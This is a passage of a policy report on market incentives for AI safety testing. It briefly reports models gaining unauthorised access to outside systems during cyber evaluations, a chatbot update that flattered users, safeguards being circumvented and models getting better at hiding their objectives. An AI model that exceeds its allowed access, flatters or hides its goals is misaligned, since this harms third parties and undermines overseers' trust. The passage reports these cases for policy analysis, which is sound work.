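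The result follows from comparing what a company gains and loses by being careless once. Let *p* be the price, *c_H* the cost of making the product carefully, *c_L* the cost of making it carelessly, *r* the interest rate per period, and *q* the chance per period that buyers notice carelessness.

1. Carelessness saves the company *c_H − c_L* now.
2. A careful company earns *p − c_H* in every period. The right to that income from the next period onwards is worth *(p − c_H)/r* today.
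3. Buyers notice with chance *q* and then leave for good, so the expected loss from carelessness is *q(p − c_H)/r*.

Care lasts only if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving, which requires

*p ≥ c_H + (r/q)(c_H − c_L)*

With an interest rate of 10 percent and a cost gap of 10, the premium depends on *q* as follows:

| Chance that buyers notice carelessness | Premium needed |
|---|---|
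| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |

If buyers always notice carelessness, they can get a company to take care that costs 10 by paying that cost plus a premium of 1. If they notice 5 percent of the time, the premium is 20, and many buyers would rather accept the careless product. Shapiro gave safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase. A developer could skip its virology tests for years without any customer noticing, whereas customers will notice within a week if a model misreads invoices.

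The premium can be smaller when customers buy often, because a cheated customer can leave sooner. Customers can therefore discipline the seller of a monthly AI subscription more easily than the seller of a machine that a factory replaces every ten years. Klein and Leffler showed that a company with growing sales also needs a smaller premium, since it has more future business to lose. A company that sells many products has more to lose too, if customers punish all of them for one failure. By that reasoning, Google should worry more about a bad model than a company that sells only AI models should. A legal minimum standard also lowers the premium, because it limits how much a careless company can save. If the law raised *c_L* by 5, the premium at a 5 percent chance of detection would fall from 20 to 10.

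Timing can also weaken the incentive. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputation works only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag. If everyone knows when a company will close, the incentive disappears. The company has no future sales to protect in its last period, so buyers expect carelessness then and refuse to pay the premium. The company then has no future premium to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Uncertainty about the closing date can preserve the incentive.

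This mechanism also requires customers who will pay for care, and they may not do so even when it protects them. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that in 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign that failed to give it an edge over its rivals. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars", referring to Robert McNamara, who had championed the campaign. Volvo had more success. It introduced the three-point belt in 1959, let competitors use the design, and became famous for safety. But unlike seat belts, which protect the person who buys the car, tests for bioweapon risk mostly protect strangers, so they can earn a premium only if customers care about other people.

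### Published tests as signals

A careful company can also try to prove its product's quality before selling it, for instance by publishing test results. Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets explains when such a *signal* is convincing. Education can distinguish productive workers, in Klein and Leffler's summary of the key assumption, if they find it less costly to obtain than others do. A test result can likewise distinguish a safe model if that result is harder to get with an unsafe one.

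Suppose an independent test costs $10 million, and a published pass brings in $30 million of extra profit. A safe model passes 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 20 percent. The maker of the safe model expects to gain $17 million by taking the test, while the maker of the unsafe one expects to lose $4 million. Only the safe model's maker takes it, so buyers can reasonably trust a pass. If the test were easier and the unsafe model passed 80 percent of the time, its maker would expect to gain $14 million and would take the test too. Buyers would then learn very little from a pass.

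AI developers mostly choose their own tests, so they can pick easy ones, or run several and publish only the most flattering results. An outside evaluator that sets the tests and publishes every result would make testing more credible, at least if the developer can't pick the evaluator for its leniency.

Test results that reveal a dangerous ability may also attract customers. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking was a warning, but it was also evidence that the model was very good at programming. Evidence that safeguards work is closer to what Spence meant by a signal, because it reflects well on a model only if the model is hard to misuse.

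Klein and Leffler proposed another way spending can reassure buyers. An expensive advertising campaign makes sense only if a company expects many years of profitable sales, so buyers can take the expense as a sign that the company has a lot to lose by cheating. A large safety laboratory could have a similar effect even if customers never read its papers, as long as they had some idea of what it cost.

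### A reputation that rivals share

When outsiders can't tell companies apart, one company's accident hurts all of them. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, called this a kind of commons, like a fishery that one boat can damage for everyone. After the Three Mile Island accident, a nuclear industry leader said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Contaminated spinach reduced sales of all salad products, including those of growers who had done nothing wrong. Barnett and King also cited stock-market research by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company issuing the recall.

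Suppose the accident in the earlier example would also cost each of five rivals $1 billion, because frightened customers stop buying AI from anyone. The industry would lose $8 billion in total, so the test would save it an expected $80 million. The company considering the test still skips it, because it counts only its own $3 billion loss. Its rivals' combined expected savings of $50 million would more than cover the test's $40 million cost. This gives them a reason to agree on common rules or fund testing together, although each would prefer the others to pay.

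This pressure fades if outsiders learn to tell companies apart. Good published tests would let customers move from a careless developer to a careful one, and the careless developer's accident could even bring the careful one new business. Each company would then bear more of the loss from its own mistakes, but would have less reason to help its rivals avoid theirs.

Arbel pointed out that when a company discovers a better safety technique, it pays for the research, but its competitors can adopt the technique for free. If safety helps sell its product, the company has a commercial reason to keep the discovery to itself.

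### Testing to forestall a law

Companies may also test to avoid legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model in which people who want regulation have to spend time and money to get it, so companies can restrain themselves just enough that campaigning isn't worth the effort. The model fitted some evidence that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals as the threat of regulation grew.

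Suppose a strict testing law would prevent $150 million of harm to the public, and getting it passed would cost its supporters $50 million. If companies do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. If they voluntarily prevent slightly more than $100 million of the harm, the law would add less than $50 million in benefits, so its supporters don't campaign. The public is then about as well off as it would be with the law, after subtracting the cost of the campaign, and the companies avoid the strictest requirements.

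The bargain depends on a credible threat of legislation. If industry lobbying raised the cost of passing the law to $150 million, companies could avoid the law without any voluntary testing, and a company might find lobbying cheaper than testing.

People may also settle for less than this calculation suggests. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reported experiments in which voters, activists and government officials all became less supportive of strict environmental rules when companies offered fairly modest voluntary programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. However, the experiments measured people's preferences rather than legislatures' actions. In AI, developers' voluntary safety frameworks did not keep California or New York from legislating.

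### Racing a rival

Competition can make a test unprofitable by raising the cost of delay. In the earlier example, delay cost $30 million. Suppose a rival plans to launch a similar model in the same month, and customers tend to stay with whichever product they adopt first. Delay might then cost $100 million, bringing the total cost of testing to $110 million. Even the company that faces $5 billion in liability would skip the test, because it would gain only $80 million from it.

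Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formalised this problem in a 2016 model that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In the model, several companies race to build a transformative AI system, and precautions slow them down. Each can improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions, but this encourages its rivals to do the same, which removes much of the advantage and leaves the extra danger. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a company thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. A company that thinks the two would be almost equally bad will take large risks to win.

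*To regulate or not* (2019) uses a slightly different set-up, in which careless developers move faster but risk a setback that hurts only themselves. The chance of a setback rises with how often they ignore precautions. Developers therefore have a self-interested reason to be careful, which would be weaker if other people suffered the damage instead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a simplified AI race game were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. A game can't reproduce how a company with lawyers and a board makes decisions, but the result suggests that a developer's willingness to test could depend on its place in the race as well as on its general attitude to risk.

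In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three laboratories that would all lose their entire stake in a catastrophe. Each wants to reach the commercial prize first and counts only its own third of the loss when deciding how fast to go. In the main example, they race through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule, the period takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. If every laboratory instead had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still race, the chance would be 53.6 percent.

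These percentages rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories in the model would choose to race that fast. The more useful result is that, in the main example, most of the incentive to hurry comes from the contest for the prize, so making each laboratory take its rivals' losses into account would not remove it. Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026. Its audits could reduce risk by encouraging more work on safety, but the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company would gain as much from hurrying as before.

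Competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can affect whether it does. If two companies are competing to supply a bank, the one whose model makes fewer mistakes may well win the contract, so both have a reason to test.

### Which harms can markets handle?

Together, these models predict plenty of testing for failures that are frequent, visible and costly to customers, such as an AI agent making unauthorised purchases. The customer notices quickly, blames the right company and can cancel the subscription, so *q* is close to 100 percent and the developer bears almost all of the loss. A law requiring companies to test for this might change little.

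Companies are likely to test too little for failures that are rare, hard to detect and harmful to outsiders. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, investigators may never find out which model it was, or whether the attacker used one. The developer's customers have lost nothing that would make them switch suppliers. The damage could also exceed what any developer could pay, which limits the effect of liability.

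Many harms fall in between. Biased hiring software may treat applicants unfairly every day without the employer or the applicants noticing, so the main obstacle is detecting the harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was easy to notice but hurt a company that had no part in the test, so liability and bad publicity matter more than customers' choices. A single policy is unlikely to suit both cases.

The main reply to this pessimism is that a successful company has many years of future profits to protect. Suppose a developer's future profits are worth $200 billion today, and a serious accident would destroy a tenth of that. The developer would lose $20 billion, so lowering the risk of an accident by one percentage point is worth $200 million to it, five times the cost of the $40 million test. On this view, an established developer should test thoroughly even for rare disasters that mostly hurt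 other people, because causing one would greatly reduce its own profits.

The argument is convincing for accidents that are spectacular and easy to trace, but much weaker for hidden ones. If there is only a 5 percent chance that anyone connects the accident to the company, the gain falls to $10 million and the test no longer pays. The argument also assumes that the company expects to survive long enough to earn its future profits. A developer that doubts this might discount them at 30 percent instead of 10, which would raise the reputation premium from 20 to 60 when buyers notice carelessness 5 percent of the time. In a race, caution may itself endanger those profits. The laboratories in Gan's model would lose everything in a catastrophe, but they still hurry because a laboratory that slows down alone is likely to lose the prize to a rival.

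## Do customers and employees reward safer developers?

Reputation makes a company careful only if its customers notice carelessness and leave because of it. Many ChatGPT users did leave over a single weekend in 2026, but they were objecting to a military contract, which had nothing to do with the model's safety tests. Other customers have pushed developers towards riskier products, and the US government tried to cut off a developer that insisted on limits.

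### Four public backlashes

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and made it far more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, the company said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. It had released the update anyway because test scores looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. It had no specific test for flattery. Customers had at first preferred the worse model, and OpenAI reversed its decision only because of public ridicule. The company then said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

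In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Some subscribers complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI gave them GPT-4o back. These subscribers put commercial pressure on OpenAI to keep selling a model with a known fault, though they weren't asking for a dangerous product.

The third backlash concerned Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which spread on Musk's social network, X. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Several days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. Most victims were not customers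 who could cancel a subscription, so governments applied much of the pressure.

The best-measured reaction came after 27 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, the government had cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use. App-tracking firms recorded what users in the United States did next:

- Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37 percent on Friday 27 February and 51 percent on Saturday, when they passed ChatGPT's daily total for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.
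- ChatGPT's downloads fell 13 percent on Saturday, after growing 14 percent the day before.
- Removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*.
- One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose 775 percent on Saturday, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

These are changes in daily flows, which can look dramatic even when few people move. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295 percent rise means that about one in 500 does. The contract was worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). Leaving aside costs, OpenAI would have had to lose about 420,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, for two full years, to lose as much revenue as the contract could bring in.

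It is also unclear what the users were rewarding. The Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Few people deleting an app could have judged who was right. They could see that one company had refused the government and the other had signed, which is much easier to understand than a system card.

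The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of whether customers care about dangerous testing, but it is unclear whether OpenAI lost any customers over it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later, so any sales lost because of the break-in would be hard to separate from sales gained from the new model. The costs of California's lawsuit and of the extra monitoring that OpenAI imposed on itself are easier to trace to the break-in.

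### What business buyers ask for

Businesses have more leverage than individual subscribers because they can ask questions before they sign. A large company usually sends a supplier a *security questionnaire* of perhaps 200 questions, and the answers often become terms of the contract. The buyer may also forbid the supplier to train models on its data, or demand an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the buyer's losses if somebody sues. Some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, according to Tomei and colleagues. An indemnity gives the supplier a direct reason to test for the failures it covers, such as copying protected text, but not for others.

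Certificates save suppliers from answering the same questions for every customer. Three are particularly relevant to AI:

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Does it reach catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over data security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, including policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | Only if the organisation includes it in its own risk assessment |
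| AIUC-1 | Whether an AI agent has safeguards for security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society, with repeated adversarial tests | Partly; it covers misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction |

SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report, though buyers treat it as a certificate. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over several months. The accountants check who can get into the company's systems but do not test the model's answers, so a developer could earn a clean Type 2 report for a model that explains how to grow a virus.

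ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is more relevant but shares a weakness with California's law. The assessor checks that the company has a process for finding and treating risks, but the company largely decides what that process has to achieve.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance, launched AIUC-1 for AI agents in 2025. AIUC-1 goes furthest because it requires tests of the product itself and includes questions about catastrophic misuse. But it certifies an agent that a business is about to buy, such as a customer-service bot. Most of the decisions that matter for catastrophic risk come earlier, when a frontier developer trains the underlying model and lets its own staff use it, and the certificate does not cover them.

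Survey evidence suggests that buyers take AI risk seriously, at least when they bear it themselves. Tomei and colleagues cite research that found uncertainty about AI risk to be a major barrier to adoption by large companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that more organisations were adopting responsible-AI policies, though progress was uneven and lagged behind the spread of the technology. Neither finding shows what buyers would give up for safety, or whether they worry about harm to outsiders.

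### A customer that punished restraint

The Pentagon was a demanding customer of Anthropic and was satisfied for a long time. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before approving it for use. They gave it prompts that mimicked real work and compared its behaviour with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.

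In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It based this decision partly on its own testing. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that its use in surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic refused to sell Claude for jobs it thought the model could not do safely, as developers are supposed to do when safety tests reveal such problems.

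On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

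Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, the official handling the negotiations emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies had dropped Claude or begun to. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions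 of dollars".

Anthropic was more reassuring in public than in court. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "the vast majority of our customers are unaffected", because the formal designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The two statements are compatible, since Hegseth's announcement went much further than the formal letter, but Anthropic had reasons to stress the damage in court and play it down to customers. A judge suspended the measures on 26 March, so the worst forecast was never fully tested. In October, Anthropic's prospectus still listed "material revenue losses" as a possibility, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

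The courts have split. On 27 August, the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case. According to its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

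The law in the San Francisco case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American supplier. The judges also saw Claude's safeguards differently. The Washington majority considered the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude part of the problem, because they had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On this reasoning, a safeguard can count as a security risk. The San Francisco court described one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial version of Claude and said Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

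Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Winning would not restore the sale, because even the San Francisco court said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The dispute is about how far a government may go beyond switching suppliers.

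Governments can also penalise a developer because its model seems too dangerous. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers until the restrictions ended. For a business that relies on Claude, this and the Pentagon dispute pose the same practical problem, that the product might suddenly become unavailable. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned in its prospectus that customers may respond by delaying purchases or demanding extra contractual protection.

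### Do public ratings change anything?

Ratings could help customers who have no time to read system cards. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, on the US scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Each company's overall score is the average across the six areas.

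| Company | Summer 2026 score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated |

OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+ for risk assessment, the area that covers testing. OpenAI was slightly ahead because it ran broader tests and worked with outside evaluators. No company did better than a D+ on "existential safety", which covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

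The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the exact scores. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. A company that discloses little scores badly even if its private work is good. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's own aims. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A buyer who cares only about tests and safeguards would do better to look at the grades for those areas.

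There is little sign that the index changes companies' behaviour. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but California's law had begun to require such frameworks in January. The index links companies' new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, declined to answer its survey. Four of the highest-ranked companies had also weakened earlier promises to pause development, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described as erosion of the voluntary system.

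Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index offers better evidence of influence. Its researchers score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their models' data, computing power, testing and use. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of that gain came from the rating process itself, because the researchers asked developers for reports and the developers disclosed information they had never published before. The average then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14, partly because the researchers had made the indicators more demanding. Still, the 2024 result suggests that a rating can get companies to publish more when the raters ask for specific facts and let companies improve their scores before publication. But publishing more takes less work than testing more, and a company with weak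 tests can still get a high transparency score.

### Employees

AI researchers are scarce and know far more about a developer's testing than its customers do. They can see when a team cuts an evaluation short, and they can leave for a competitor. In a 2025 report, the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, but so may its rapid growth and rising share value.

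Resignations have sometimes brought quick results. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. The same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing their shares. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would release former employees from those terms. Giving way carried little risk for the company compared with the harm it would suffer if other researchers decided not to work there.

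Employees don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated him within days. Many employees also owned shares in the company. Like the company itself, a researcher who would lose $2 million if a launch failed has a financial reason to overlook a worrying test result.

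The Pentagon dispute showed that employees will sometimes support a competitor. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working at major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although OpenAI had taken over Anthropic's contract. They signed in a personal capacity, and neither company had to act in response.

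In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a slowdown. The letter may have influenced them, but the Hugging Face break-in had also happened since the calmer debate of the spring. The signatories addressed the government and did not threaten to stop work. Many may have thought that no single employer could slow down safely while its competitors continued.

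Speaking up can be risky for an employee. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

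Outsiders can't tell from these accounts which rule the researchers broke, if any. A developer needs to protect secrets such as unreleased hacking techniques, but an evaluator with a week's access needs employees who will say where to look. If staff can't tell which conversations could get them fired, many will probably say less, even if the company never intended that. The Future of Life Institute found a similar problem at Meta. It rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable in its index, but found that the company undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors should at least make it clearer what its staff may tell them.

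## What do investors and insurers demand?

A developer can discourage its staff from discussing a safety problem with outsiders, but once it sells shares to the public, US securities law requires it to tell buyers about the main risks. Insurers can ask for more, since a company must answer their questions before it gets a policy. So far, investors have shown more interest in growth than in testing, and many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI rather than inspect it.

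### How investors could reward testing

Before a company first sells shares to the public, in an *initial public offering* (IPO), it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The standard form, the S-1, contains the prospectus, which must describe what makes the shares risky. If the filing contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A developer with bad test results must therefore consider whether investors would want to know about them.

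The banks that sell the shares, called *underwriters*, can face the same suits. Their main defence is to show that they investigated the company properly, which is called *due diligence*. A bank's lawyers might ask a developer for the full results behind a system card, a list of incidents, and proof that staff follow the safety framework. A company that never ran the tests would have little of this evidence to provide. Venture capital firms can ask the same questions before they invest in a private company, although they may not insist on full answers if many other investors want to invest.

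Testing could also raise a developer's share price. Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion and see a 2 percent chance of an accident that would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is $2 billion. Convincing tests that halved the risk should add $1 billion to the company's value, 25 times the cost of the $40 million test in the earlier example. But $1 billion is only 0.1 percent of the company's value, and shares often move by more than that in an hour, so the executives who paid for the test would probably never see the gain.

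### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

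Much of this is ordinary legal caution, but some of it concerns testing directly. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Mills reported that in one case a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more login details, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

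ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) recounted that Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. Nolan reported the company's warning that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives. Investors depend on a developer's tests to know what they are buying, so this warning also affects how far they can rely on the others.

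The company expects a safety failure to damage its reputation, even if the failure is another developer's. It wrote that an incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Barnett and King compared this kind of shared reputation to a commons. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have a stake in how well OpenAI tests its models, though their shares give them no say in it. A pension fund that owned shares in several developers would have a reason to press all of them to test their models well.

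The filing is less encouraging on competition, where it presents testing as a cost to shareholders. Anthropic said it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if evaluations showed that a model needed more testing, which could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as a refusal to slow down alone, because Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but wanted anything further to apply across the industry. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. The race models discussed earlier predict much the same behaviour from a company that fears a rival will win.

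The duty to keep the filing accurate brought out new information. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In a further amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Investors learned this within days, when Anthropic might have preferred to talk about its revenue.

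### Discipline or legal protection?

Some people think such disclosure makes a company behave better. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praised the transparency required in US markets and told Ortutay that it lets people decide whether to help finance the business. Writing the document may also help inside the company, because executives, lawyers and 22 underwriters have to look for problems and agree on how to describe them.

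The courts have made vague warnings riskier. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Facebook, which had warned that its users' data could be misused when it already had been. Anthropic seems to have written with this kind of case in mind. It stated that people "have been" able to circumvent its safeguards and may do so again, and it reported the break-ins during testing as things that had happened, with details.

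Others see the warnings mainly as protection for the company. A shareholder who loses money after an accident has a weaker case if the prospectus warned of it, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. On this view, a long list of risks mostly reflects the lawyers' caution and is weak evidence of the tests' quality.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, raised a different objection, that a prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to the company. This is again the problem of external harm, since even an honest prospectus would discuss a bioweapon attack only to the extent that it might lower the value of investors' shares. Chakravorti, a business school dean, keeps a register of 103 AI risks, and found that the filing mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions the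 loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else.

Being candid about AI risk can also hurt a company. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives its competitors a good reason to say less. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had already toned down what it said about both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company.

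The specific disclosures are more useful than the general ones because an outsider can compare the account of the four break-ins with Anthropic's earlier reports and ask what the company will do now that it has passed its own threshold. But securities law only requires a company to disclose what it already knows, so a developer that never tests whether its model can help with a weapon has no bad result to report. The banks may catch this gap in due diligence if they know enough to ask for the test.

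### Share prices and shareholder votes

Demand for the shares was strong despite the warnings. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares at $83, and on 19 November they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the IPO price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO. The earlier record was SpaceX's $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

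This doesn't prove that investors ignored the risks. They may have lowered their valuations to account for them and still thought the shares cheap, and Anthropic had been issuing similar warnings for years. But analysts' published reasoning suggests that safety testing was not a high priority for them. Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic in five weighted categories, none of them named for safety or testing. Under governance, it asked whether the founders would keep control and whether the company's independent trust would keep its status.

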